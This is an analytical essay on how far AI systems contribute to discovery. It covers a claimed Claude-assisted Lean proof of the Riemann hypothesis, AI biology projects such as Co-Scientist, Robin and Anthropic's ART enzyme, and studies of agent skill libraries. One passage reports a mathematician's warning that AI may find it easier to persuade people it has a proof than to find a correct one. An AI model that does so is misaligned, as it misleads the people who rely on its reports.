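Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. The method also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions.

In a four-page note, Alpöge says the argument descends from one by Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 proved a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov built a function with a repeated zero at every point he wanted to count. A polynomial of degree 100, for instance, has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a fivefold zero at each point, there can be at most 20 points, compared with 100 if the zeros are single. Testing for repeated zeros relies on calculus, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that this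 technique does not work for whole numbers.

Alpöge's substitute was a long chain of theta lifts, which are transformations between highly symmetric functions. Claude suggested that the chain should have about √X links to study primes up to X, or 1,000 links for primes up to a million. Alpöge chose the starting point and guided the work to the right setting, but admits having little mastery of some of the mathematics Claude then used.

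Experts' first impressions are that the proof draws on an enormous amount of existing work. Tao's initial view was that it uses the full power of modern developments in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a network of links between number theory and other fields. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Some of its sources were only weeks old. Alpöge recognised Stepanov's method, without the repeated zeros, in an argument OpenAI had included among its recent results.

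This evidence favours recombination, but it does not rule out a new theory. Most new theories also make heavy use of old ones, and the chain of theta lifts may turn out to be a new idea of lasting importance. The length of the code doesn't show how much of the proof is new. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge conceded the code is full of unnecessary material. Within five days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite it in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide that includes a census of the published results the proof uses. But the guide is unfinished and takes its central steps from the Lean code, so it can't yet be used to separate the old ideas from the new ones.

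The essay on Schneier's site was therefore right about how AI works on most of these problems, but it overestimated how much that limits AI. Tao had allowed that a new connection might be enough for the Riemann hypothesis, and the essay said AI is good at finding connections. If recombination can solve even that problem, the lack of new theory is a much smaller barrier than it seemed in August.

The Lean proof depends much more on engineering than the unit distance result does. Its library builds directly on only one other, Mathlib, the standard collection of formal mathematics. Claude therefore had to prove, from Mathlib, all the published theorems that the argument uses and Mathlib lacks, rather than just cite them.

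This code is also why anyone believes the result. One expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that Alpöge's note read like the work of "an insane person" and that only the Lean proof made it worth taking seriously. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks: that the formal statement is the real Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves this exact statement, and that the proof is valid. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written programs accepted the proof.

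Here literature synthesis and engineering skill do seem to make each other more valuable. A system that can draw on half a century of number theory will produce arguments that no single person can referee. Extra breadth mostly produces more arguments that nobody can trust, unless the system can also write them in Lean so that a computer can check them. The effect should be strongest for long proofs and weak for short ones such as the unit distance disproof, which experts could check by reading.

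However, Lean checks only the formal proof it is given. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's own Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to its written proof. In such a case, the theorem can be correct even if the written proof is wrong.

Alpöge guided Claude to the Riemann proof, which complicates any conclusion about what AI can do. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof, unlike other recent results, seems to have needed Alpöge's expertise. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compares Alpöge to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Alpöge had hoped since student days to attack the problem, and had tried to learn every tool that might help.

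A rough comparison is Sumner's earlier attempt, in the summer, to have an unreleased version of Claude settle the Riemann hypothesis. According to Scientific American, the model tried 650 ideas that did not work and used 60 subordinate copies of Claude to vet them. But it raised the proportion of zeros proven to lie on the critical line to at least 67.2 percent. James Maynard of the University of Oxford saw no way for those methods to prove the full hypothesis, because even a result of 100 percent would allow for rare exceptions among infinitely many zeros.

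By November, a number theorist, Alpöge, had replaced an engineer in guiding work on the problem. That could explain the success, but so could the results OpenAI published in October. These included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* calls an important stepping stone. Claude may also have improved. A fair test of Alpöge's contribution would require giving the same model the same October papers without Alpöge's guidance.

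### Failures that nobody reports

The solved problems are a biased sample of the problems people have given to AI. Daniel Litt, another of the nine authors on the unit distance problem, observes that the best autonomous work has come from running models on entire lists of problems, of which they solve some portion. OpenAI found its unit distance proof this way. It later measured how often its models could solve that problem with different amounts of computing power, but its announcement doesn't include how many other problems in the collection the model failed to solve.

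Wood similarly complains that readers of the announcement do not see the many times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Wood also warns that it will often be easier for AI to persuade people that it has a proof than to find a correct one. Lean removes most of this problem for results that come with a formal proof, but it does not show how many attempts ended with no proof.

When failures are not reported, it is hard to know which ability produced the successes. Suppose a company tries 1,000 open problems and solves 20, and its model borrowed ideas from a distant field in 18 of the 20 successes and 900 of the 980 failures. The model then succeeded in 18 of 918 attempts with borrowing (2.0 percent) and 2 of 82 without (2.4 percent), so borrowing made no useful difference. Readers who saw only the 20 published proofs could not discover this, and borrowing would look to them like the key to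 success.

The Riemann hypothesis avoids one form of this bias. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues that earlier successes might have been famous problems that happened to be easy for AI, whereas people had named this one in advance as a warning sign (quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Because it was named in advance, its proof is much stronger evidence of AI's ability than another solution picked from a long list.

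It does not show how many attempts on the Riemann hypothesis produced nothing, or how they differed from Alpöge's. The failed attempt in the summer is public partly because it produced a partial result worth publishing. Live Science's *This is what happened with Claude and me* reports that the mathematician Youness Lamzouri confirmed this result by a more intuitive method and then extended it. An attempt that ended with 650 bad ideas and no partial result would have been just as informative about what Claude lacked, but there would have been much less reason to write it up.

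## Findings in biology and medicine

A computer can often check a Lean proof or score a new program within minutes. In biology, checking an idea usually requires a laboratory experiment that people have to run. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes testing whether drugs help eye cells absorb debris. Each test took about four hours, but the scientists first had to grow the cells into a full layer and let them mature for seven days. The result was also less conclusive than a proof, because a drug that works on cells in a dish may still fail in an animal or a patient.

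Literature synthesis should matter more in biology than in software, because when a laboratory can test only five or ten drugs at a time, its results depend heavily on which ones it picks. But with so few tests, it is also hard to tell whether a shortlist succeeded through good selection or luck.

### How resistance genes spread between species

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe Google's AI co-scientist in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*. A scientist writes a research goal, and one agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses. Other agents criticise the hypotheses, rank them through simulated debates and improve the best ones. All the agents ran on Gemini 2.0, an older Google language model.

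The system's best-known result concerns phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage packs its DNA into a shell called a capsid and uses a tail to get the DNA into a bacterium. Some stretches of bacterial DNA, called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), make their own capsids and can carry antibiotic-resistance genes from one bacterium to another. A phage's tail usually limits it to a few hosts, so biologists wanted to know how these islands had reached several species, including *E. coli* and *Klebsiella pneumoniae*.

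José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London gave Co-Scientist a little background and a question they had already answered with experiments they had not yet published. Its top-ranked hypothesis, produced within two days, matched their finding that the islands use tails from many different phages, which lets them enter more kinds of bacteria.

*A Human-AI Theorem Connecting Spontaneous and Field-Induced Mechanisms of Collective Behavior* (2026) notes that the biologists had needed years to establish this mechanism, and that some of Co-Scientist's other hypotheses opened new lines of research. Comparing two days with several years exaggerates the time saved, though, because Co-Scientist did none of the experiments that showed the hypothesis was right. The biologists also gave it a question they knew had an interesting answer, an advantage that a scientist choosing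 a new project doesn't have.

Co-Scientist couldn't have looked up the full answer, which was unpublished, but much of it was already in print. New Scientist reported in March 2025 that Penadés's team had published a paper in 2023 on how these islands take tails from phages, and that Co-Scientist had this paper to work from. When the paper came out, the team thought an island could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. It later learned that islands can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés replied that everything had been published, but in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together.

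This reply concedes the facts behind the objection but still describes real literature synthesis. It is less clear how difficult the step was. New Scientist suggested that Co-Scientist may have missed the apparent limitation that had held the biologists back. If so, it benefited from not sharing one of the field's assumptions, as the outsiders who won scientific contests may also have done.

Co-Scientist's results were less impressive in a broader comparison. For 11 research goals, biomedical experts ranked its proposals against those of three ordinary language models, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this was close to the 2.5 that each system would average if the experts liked all four equally.

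### Drugs for leukaemia

Gottweis and colleagues also used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. This time nobody knew the answers in advance. Oncologists reviewed the system's top 30 candidates and chose five to test in the laboratory, where three stopped leukaemia cells from growing. One of the three, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a trial on patients who had received many other treatments. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead.

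The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence of working against this leukaemia. Experts picked three from the new list, and one, KIRA6, was effective. The table gives the concentration of KIRA6 that halved growth in four kinds of leukaemia cell and in a control line of non-cancerous blood cells.

| Cells | Concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
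| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (control) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the control, which suggests that a dose could kill those leukaemia cells and spare healthy ones. But HL-60 and MOLM-13 needed five to ten times as much of the drug as the control, so a dose high enough to stop them would do even more harm to the non-cancerous cells.

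Across the two rounds, four of eight drugs worked. Many drugs can harm cancer cells in a dish, so this is a good result only if drugs chosen another way would do worse. If a quarter of all drugs would pass the same test, eight drugs chosen at random would include at least four successes 11 percent of the time. The oncologists also deserve some of the credit, because they decided which of Co-Scientist's candidates to test.

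Co-Scientist also proposed three targets for treating liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in small pieces of lab-grown liver tissue. One of these drugs was vorinostat, which American regulators had already approved for a type of cancer.

Wider access to the literature might improve these predictions. Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers, so it can miss important work behind paywalls. It also finds few reports of failed experiments, because scientists seldom publish them. A drug that several laboratories have tried without success can therefore look promising and untested.

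### Robin's two rounds of experiments

FutureHouse, which built PaperQA2, also built Robin. Unlike Kosmos, which works with data that scientists already have, Robin proposes new experiments and uses the results to choose the next ones. It has two agents for searching the literature, Crow and Falcon, and one for analysing data, Finch.

FutureHouse asked Robin for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and listed ten mechanisms that might contribute to the disease. A language model compared the mechanisms in pairs and gave the top rank to one involving the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells at the back of the eye. These cells engulf and digest worn-out pieces of the light-sensing cells, a process called phagocytosis. They do this less well in people with macular degeneration, so Robin proposed looking for drugs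 that would increase phagocytosis.

Robin then drew on about 400 papers to suggest 30 existing drugs, which the language model also ranked. The scientists tested the top five, according to the preprint, or ten, according to FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025). The most important success was Y-27632, a compound that blocks enzymes called Rho kinases (ROCK).

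Robin next suggested measuring how Y-27632 changed gene activity in the cells. Finch found that *ABCA1*, the gene for a pump that removes fats from cells, had become three times as active. Robin also proposed a second set of drugs, and the scientists tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which Japanese doctors already prescribe for glaucoma.

The size of ripasudil's effect is uncertain. Finch calculated that the drug increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, whereas a human scientist who analysed the same experiment calculated 1.75-fold. The scientist also subtracted background light, but there was very little of it, so this step probably doesn't explain the difference. The drug helped in both analyses, but a fourfold disagreement over the size of an effect could easily change which drug a laboratory pursues.

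It is also unclear whether ripasudil is better than Y-27632. The scientists used each drug at the highest concentration they found proposed in the literature, 100 micromolar for ripasudil and 20 micromolar for Y-27632. Ripasudil may have performed better because the cells received five times as much of it. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need different doses and longer exposure.

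FutureHouse's announcement called the project's intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven", but people also shaped it. They ran the experiments and used fluorescent beads, which were easier to obtain, instead of the eye debris that Robin had proposed. Experts in the field had to write careful instructions before Finch's analyses were reliable. The language model that ranked the drugs followed a prompt based on experts' comparisons of Robin's ideas.

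Robin's ability to plan seems to have mattered little. Robin almost always used its tools in the same order, so the team replaced the flexible version with a fixed sequence of steps. Robin might have found ripasudil from the literature alone, since the drug is in the same class as Y-27632 and doctors already use it in the eye. A control run, in which Robin proposed the second set of drugs without seeing the first results, would show how much the experiments contributed.

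### What eye researchers already knew

Robin's inference has the same form as Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. The literature already reported that ROCK inhibitors increase phagocytosis and that poor phagocytosis may contribute to dry macular degeneration, so ROCK inhibitors might treat the disease.

Mao and Finnemann (2021) had published strong evidence for the first link in *Acute RhoA/Rho Kinase Inhibition Is Sufficient to Restore Phagocytic Capacity*. They studied rat retinal cells that could not engulf debris because they lacked either a particular receptor or the protein that activates it. The ROCK inhibitor Y-27632 increased the amount of debris inside the cells 2.6-fold when the receptor was missing and about sixfold when the protein was missing. They noted that doctors already used ROCK inhibitors in the eye, and suggested using them to treat the inherited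 blindness that a faulty receptor causes.

Their results also give a reason for caution about treating macular degeneration with Y-27632. When healthy cells had both the receptor and its activating protein, the drug did not affect an early step in engulfing debris. It may therefore help only if the patient's cells have a fault that it can bypass.

Another group came even closer to Robin's conclusion in November 2024, six months before the preprint. In *Thrombospondin 1 Mediates Autophagy Upon Inhibition of the Rho-Associated Protein Kinase Inhibitor*, Catral, Tse and colleagues (2024) gave a ROCK inhibitor to the same line of human retinal cells that FutureHouse later used. The drug increased a measure of autophagy, the process by which cells break down their own waste, by 56 percent. The researchers named ROCK as a possible target for treating macular degeneration and noted that doctors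 could use compounds already approved for glaucoma, which include ripasudil.

Tran reports in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that FutureHouse said it knew of no other group that had proposed ROCK inhibitors for the dry form of the disease. That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 paper by Catral and colleagues. They wrote about macular degeneration in general, but they wanted to prevent the build-up of waste typical of the dry form, and they warned that the treatment might increase the risk of the wet form. FutureHouse has a better claim to being first to propose ripasudil by name and to propose treating the dry form by increasing phagocytosis.

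The neuroscientist Konrad Kording told Tran that anyone in the field would have recognised the hypothesis as meaningful. Andrew White, a co-founder of FutureHouse, replied that people were calling it obvious only in retrospect, and that what matters is whether it helps patients. Kording's point weakens the case for Robin's originality, but White is right that an obvious idea can still be useful if nobody has tested it. Human researchers had not tested this one, even though its parts had already been published.

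The final paper, *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature*. Its authors include Silvia Finnemann, the senior author of the 2021 study. By then the team had also tested Robin's ideas on cells taken directly from human eyes. The paper adds a second candidate, KL001, which increases phagocytosis by acting on the cells' daily clock. FutureHouse knows of no earlier proposal to treat the disease this way, so KL001 is probably the more original suggestion. However, nobody has given it to a person, whereas ripasudil already has a safety record.

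### A repeating pattern in viral DNA

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery that began with DNA rather than papers. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) introduced the company's new biology laboratory, set up to test whether general AI models could find unknown kinds of molecular machinery.

Scientists asked Claude to search public databases for interesting examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours. The agents picked out about 3,500 candidates, narrowed them to 20, and wrote a detailed report on each. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks or months for this kind of analysis.

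One agent examining raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase noticed a repeating sequence. It recognised that the pattern resembled CRISPR, counted the repeats and measured the gaps between them. It then searched the literature for earlier descriptions of the pattern.

Earlier studies had already found the enzyme in an unusually large phage. Anthropic says the new findings were the repeats and a neighbouring gene for a protein with no known function. It named the whole system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. Its first laboratory experiments showed that cells copy the repeats into a series of short RNAs, as they do with CRISPR repeats.

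Literature search played a much smaller part here than in Robin. The agent found the pattern by examining data, and literature search then helped establish that it was new. The agent did need some knowledge of the literature, because a repeating sequence is much more interesting to someone who knows about CRISPR. Claude presumably had that knowledge from training, so removing its search tool would not have stopped it from noticing the resemblance to CRISPR.

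Luck may also have played a part. Anthropic's technical report describes ten reruns that missed the array. If each run has a one-in-eleven chance of finding the pattern, 20 independent runs still have an 85 percent chance of finding it at least once, which is closer to massive search than to an expert's careful reading.

No one yet knows what ART does. In Amodei's CRISPR example, gene editing came decades after the first strange DNA repeats were found, and Claude has only done something like that first step for ART. Finding out whether ART can edit genes will take many more experiments, and it may turn out to do something else.

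### Who found it first

Within days of the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described the same system. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes him calling it "essentially the same finding" rather than just a study of a related family of proteins.

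NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Mestre had used Claude extensively in his research and had shared unpublished material with it. This raised the possibility that Claude was repeating something it had learned from him. Anthropic says it did not train the model on users' conversations, and NDTV reports no established evidence that the company used Mestre's work.

The ten unsuccessful reruns weakly support Anthropic's position, because a model that had learned about the array from Mestre would probably have found it more often. The reruns don't settle the matter, since a model can learn a fact in training and still fail to recall it in most attempts.

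If Claude did find the array independently, Mestre's work affects who deserves credit but does little to weaken the evidence of Claude's ability. It would help check the finding, because a specialist would have reached the same result separately, as Penadés's team did with the phage tails. It would also show that a human researcher could find the pattern. Other scientists who spoke to reporters were more concerned about how early the work is. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results very interesting but preliminary, and said they do not demonstrate gene editing.

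### Designing proteins that stick to a target

Reading seems to matter even less in designing protein binders, new proteins that attach to a chosen target. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein. Anthropic reported work on binders with a general-purpose model in August 2026, and OpenAI followed in November with its GPT-6 models.

OpenAI's models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job scientists usually give to specialised biology software. That software still helped supply the amino-acid sequences and choose which candidates to make. In laboratory tests, about 11 percent of the designs based on GPT-6.2's work bound to their targets, and there was evidence of binding for all five targets.

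A success rate of 11 percent is useful because laboratories can test many proteins at once. If the designs succeed or fail independently, a batch of 20 has a 90 percent chance of containing at least one that binds.

The result is good evidence that a general model can run a complicated design process. It is weaker evidence of how much the model added to the specialised software, which might have produced many of the same binders if run by a simple script. Comparing the model with such a script on the same targets would measure the model's contribution. Binding is only the first requirement for a drug, which must also have the right effect on its target and be safe.

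### Where reading made the difference

The five projects used literature and engineering in very different proportions.

| Project | Part played by the literature | Engineering done by the AI | Part played by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, phage tails | Supplied most of the hypothesis | Little | Chose the question and had already done the experiments |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia | Supplied the case for each drug | Little | Chose which drugs to test and tested them |
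| Robin, eye disease | Supplied the mechanism and the class of drug | Analysed the laboratory data | Altered the test, ran it and repeated the analysis |
| Claude, enzyme search | Checked whether the pattern was new | Searched DNA databases | Chose the type of enzyme and ran the first tests |
| GPT-6.2, protein binders | Little direct part | Wrote code and used design software | Tested the designs |

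In four of the projects, the AI relied mainly on one ability. Robin is the only clear case of an AI using both, and even there a scientist who analysed the same data also found that the drug worked. Finch saved that scientist some effort, but the discovery didn't depend on Finch. These projects are successes that companies and laboratories chose to publish, so they have the same selection problem as the solved problems in mathematics.

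Checking ideas against the literature may be as valuable as getting ideas from it. When Gottweis and colleagues tested the parts of Co-Scientist separately, they found that giving the reviewing agent a search tool prevented hypotheses that seemed original but were implausible. This filtering could save more time in biology than in software, because testing a bad idea can take a week in the laboratory.

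A direct test of what literature search adds would compare drugs proposed by a system that has it with drugs proposed by the same system without it. If 30 percent of the first list and 20 percent of the second would work on cells, a laboratory would have to test about 290 drugs from each list to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Robin's team tested about 20 treatments in total.

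## Carrying solutions from one project to the next

Forecasts of much faster science depend on each discovery making later ones easier. That requires transfer, which means using a solution or method from one project in another. Transfer takes the least work when a project produces a method, such as a tool or proof technique, that works on other problems with little change.

Reusing a solution from an earlier project can draw on both abilities in the forecasters' claim, literature synthesis and engineering skill. Someone has to notice that the old solution is relevant, which is similar to finding the right paper, and then adapt it to the new problem, which often takes engineering. Psychologists have studied these two steps separately in people.

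### The general and the tumour

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a puzzle about a patient with a stomach tumour. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, and a weak ray would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. In one experiment, only 4 of 50 students found this solution without help.

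Other students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads would blow up a large force, so the general sends small groups down many roads, and they all reach the fortress at the same time.

In one experiment, 27 students memorised this story along with two irrelevant ones, then tried the puzzle. Of the 12 who got a hint that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it (92 percent). Of the 15 who got no hint, only 3 solved it (20 percent), and two of those gave partial solutions and said they had not thought to use the stories. Both groups remembered the general's story about equally well, so the students without a hint knew what they needed but didn't see that it applied.

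The groups were very small, but Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that the hint made a significant difference. Pedone et al. (2001) summarise the early experiments as showing that about 10 percent of people solve the puzzle without a story, about 30 percent solve it after reading one, and about another 50 percent solve it after a hint.

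Noticing that the story applied was the bigger obstacle, but adapting it was also hard. Among students given a hint, 76 percent solved the puzzle when the general in the story split up his army to attack, compared with 49 percent when he split it up for a parade.

Gick and Holyoak also asked 45 students to work out what the general should do. Of the 22 who thought of splitting the army, only 9 (41 percent) then solved the tumour puzzle, compared with 76 percent of students who read the finished solution. Most students had proposed several plans for the general, about three on average, which may have made it harder to recognise the useful one. A solution that someone else has selected and written up seems easier to reuse than one's own rough notes.

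Stories also had drawbacks. Students who read about the attack proposed an average of 1.17 other solutions, compared with 2.12 for students who read no story. Some students also transferred a bad idea. Of the 24 who suggested that the general send groups one after another down a single road, 10 suggested spreading the radiation over time, which would not spare the healthy tissue. Only 3 of the other 21 suggested this.

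### Searching by purpose

An ordinary search engine would not have helped these students much, because a story about a fortress shares few words with a puzzle about a tumour. Tom Hope, Aniket Kittur and colleagues addressed this problem in *Accelerating Innovation Through Analogy Mining* (2017) by separating a product's purpose from its mechanism, or how it works. In the fortress story, the purpose is to overwhelm a target without triggering damage on the way, and the mechanism is to split the force and bring it together at the end.

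Paid annotators marked the purpose and the mechanism in descriptions of product ideas, and a neural network learned to represent each purpose and each mechanism as a list of numbers. Searches could then find products with a similar purpose but a different mechanism. People who saw examples found this way were more likely to come up with creative ideas than people who saw examples from a standard text search.

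This is good evidence that software can give people the kind of hint that Gick and Holyoak's students needed. But judges rated the ideas without anyone building them, and the AI research ideas that Si and colleagues studied looked better before people carried them out than after.

### How an agent stores a solution

Agents can keep what they learn in a skill library, a store of written procedures or code for use in later tasks. An early example was Voyager (2023), an agent that played the video game Minecraft. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review, describes how Voyager built a library of programs as it explored one world, then reused them in a new one.

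Suppose an agent has to add up a shop's sales for March. It adds the column of amounts and gets $5,000, but the bank statement shows $4,640. The agent finds that three refunds of $120 each were entered as text in brackets, so the spreadsheet left them out of the sum. When it converts them to negative numbers, the totals match.

The agent first saves the trace, a full record of what it did and what happened. A language model then generalizes the trace into a short rule: "Before adding up amounts, look for bracketed text and convert it to negative numbers." The system indexes the rule under a description such as "spreadsheet totals that don't match another record".

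A month later, somebody asks the agent to check a hospital's budget. The system compares the request with the stored descriptions, retrieves the closest rule and adds it to the agent's prompt. The agent then has to adapt the rule. If the hospital uses brackets to mark estimates, converting the bracketed figures to negative numbers would create a new error.

A rule that names the shop's file would be too specific to use in the hospital, while "brackets always mean negative numbers" would be too general and would do harm. The agent has to choose how general to make the rule after seeing only one case.

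Storing a solution also takes work. If writing and testing a rule takes as much computing as solving the task six times, and each use of the rule saves half the computing the task needs, the rule breaks even only after twelve uses. A big library of rules therefore wastes computing if agents use each rule only once, even if the rules are good.

### Whether memory helps on later tasks

In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested a memory that works in much this way. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded and writes short notes on what to do or avoid next time. For each new task, the system retrieves the notes that seem most relevant.

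With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the memory raised the success rate on a set of website tasks from 40.5 to 48.8 percent and cut the average number of steps from 9.7 to 8.3. The success rate for fixing bugs in real software rose from 34.2 to 38.8 percent. Notes on failures contributed to these gains. On the shopping tasks, the agent succeeded 39.0 percent of the time without memory, 46.5 percent with notes from successes alone and 49.7 percent with notes from failures as well.

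These figures measure whether the agent succeeded, not whether it reused anything. The tasks also use the same few websites, so a note about where a shop keeps its order history can help even if it contains no general method.

Tasks that span several websites are a harder test of transfer. Ouyang and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on these tasks rose from 10.3 to 13.8 percent. The percentages fit a set of 29 tasks, so the rise is one extra success. Across all three models they tested, successes rose from 5 to 9 out of 87 attempts. The increase is encouraging, but the evidence for transfer between websites is much weaker than the evidence for learning to use one.

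### Libraries that nobody borrowed from

A direct way to measure reuse is to look for stored material in later solutions. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) does this for LEGO-Prover, a system meant to prove harder theorems by building a library of lemmas, small results that help prove bigger ones.

LEGO-Prover had stored more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 of them were in the prompts for its final, successful attempts. Only one appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. A looser search, by name only, found six lemmas that the system had used twice.

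The researchers found much the same with TroVE, which writes small programs to answer mathematics questions and saves useful functions. Across 3,201 questions, it reused its own functions in three correct answers, two of which used a function that checks whether a number is prime. When the researchers stopped TroVE from importing saved functions and let it use those attempts to write new solutions, its accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested.

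A model might rewrite a lemma instead of copying it, so searching for exact matches could miss some reuse. To check this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave each problem its own library, which made sharing between problems impossible. On a sample of 12 problems, LEGO-Prover solved only one fewer than with a shared library. In a follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), they measured how closely proofs resembled the stored lemmas. Retrieved lemmas influenced individual proofs, but they were no more likely to appear in two proofs than lemmas the system had never retrieved.

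The follow-up also found a simpler explanation for LEGO-Prover's good results. Each of its attempts used roughly six times as much computing as an attempt by the simpler system it had beaten. Using GPT-4o on a fifth of the test problems, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3 percent and the simpler system 23.1 percent with equal numbers of attempts. With equal computing budgets, LEGO-Prover's score fell to 23.8 percent, almost eliminating its advantage.

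The researchers suspect that TroVE's questions were too varied for new functions to help, and that standard programming libraries already covered what the questions had in common. If so, human programmers had written the reusable functions before TroVE started. The models were also weak by current standards, so these results are poor evidence of what today's agents can do.

A newer experiment found a modest benefit. In *ProofEvolve*, Ye, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a system work through 9,968 theorems and store 5,546 of its own proofs, all checked in Lean, in a library. The system then attempted 744 different theorems. Retrieving relevant proofs from the library raised the share it solved by about four percentage points, or about 30 theorems. Retrieving random proofs from it gave no improvement, so the gain did not come simply from a longer prompt or more examples of Lean.

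### Skills written by people and by agents

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared skills people had selected with skills agents wrote for themselves. A skill here is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts or reference material. Contributors had to write skills for a whole class of problems, and checks rejected any that gave away the answer to a particular task.

The benchmark has 87 tasks in fields such as finance, natural science and software. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, the human-curated skills raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. The benefit in ordinary work is probably smaller, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

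They tested self-written skills on three of the combinations.

| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents did worse with skills they wrote themselves than with no skills. One session read the task and wrote the skills, with instructions not to solve the task, and a fresh session then attempted it. The skills therefore contained what the model already believed about the task rather than lessons from solving a similar one, so the result is weaker evidence against learning from experience than it looks.

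The set-up caused other problems. Li and colleagues read a small sample of the records and found that, in 10 of 12 attempts by Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the skills it had written. In a Claude Code attempt, writing the skills used up the time for the task itself. One of the clearest successes was a skill that listed the exact faults in the program the agent had to repair, so that skill would have been useless on any other program.

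Some skills were wrong. In one, an agent wrote that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimetres, and the agent in the next session relied on this and gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The human-curated skill included a warning against that assumption. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept millimetres too, so the task's wording may have contributed to the error.

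On an earlier version of the benchmark, described in *SoK* (2026), self-written skills lowered success by only 1.3 points on average. The difference could have several causes, because the agents were different and, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out, the benchmark's tasks have changed between versions. Agents showed no gain in either version from writing skills before they had any experience of the work.

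Li and colleagues' main results also provide a rough test of whether expert knowledge and an agent's own ability reinforce each other. With the same agent software, human-curated skills added 4.1 points for the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, 25.7 for the middling GLM 5.1 and 15.8 for the strongest, GPT-5.5. The two therefore reinforced each other between the weak and middling models (an interaction of +21.6 points) but not between the middling and strong ones (−9.9). This may be because a weak model can't carry out the procedure a skill describes, while a strong one has already learned part of it. Skills helped most in natural science (28.8 points) and least in mathematics (9.7), which fits the idea that they add most where models have learned least from training.

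### Finding the right skill

The skills in SkillsBench are in a folder beside the task, and agents usually found them. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) made the right skills harder to find by adding irrelevant ones or having agents search a collection of 34,000 skills, and the benefit of skills fell substantially. These changes removed something like the hint Gick and Holyoak gave their students, which told them that the answer was close at hand.

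How often an agent uses its skill library is an unreliable measure of transfer, because an agent can use skills frequently without ever applying one to a new kind of problem. In *SkillAny* (2026), an agent used retrieved skills in 31 to 56 percent of its steps, depending on the website. In *SkillCraft* (2026), agents used each skill between 2.3 and 4.9 times on average, and more often on harder tasks, because those tasks required the same sequence of operations repeatedly.

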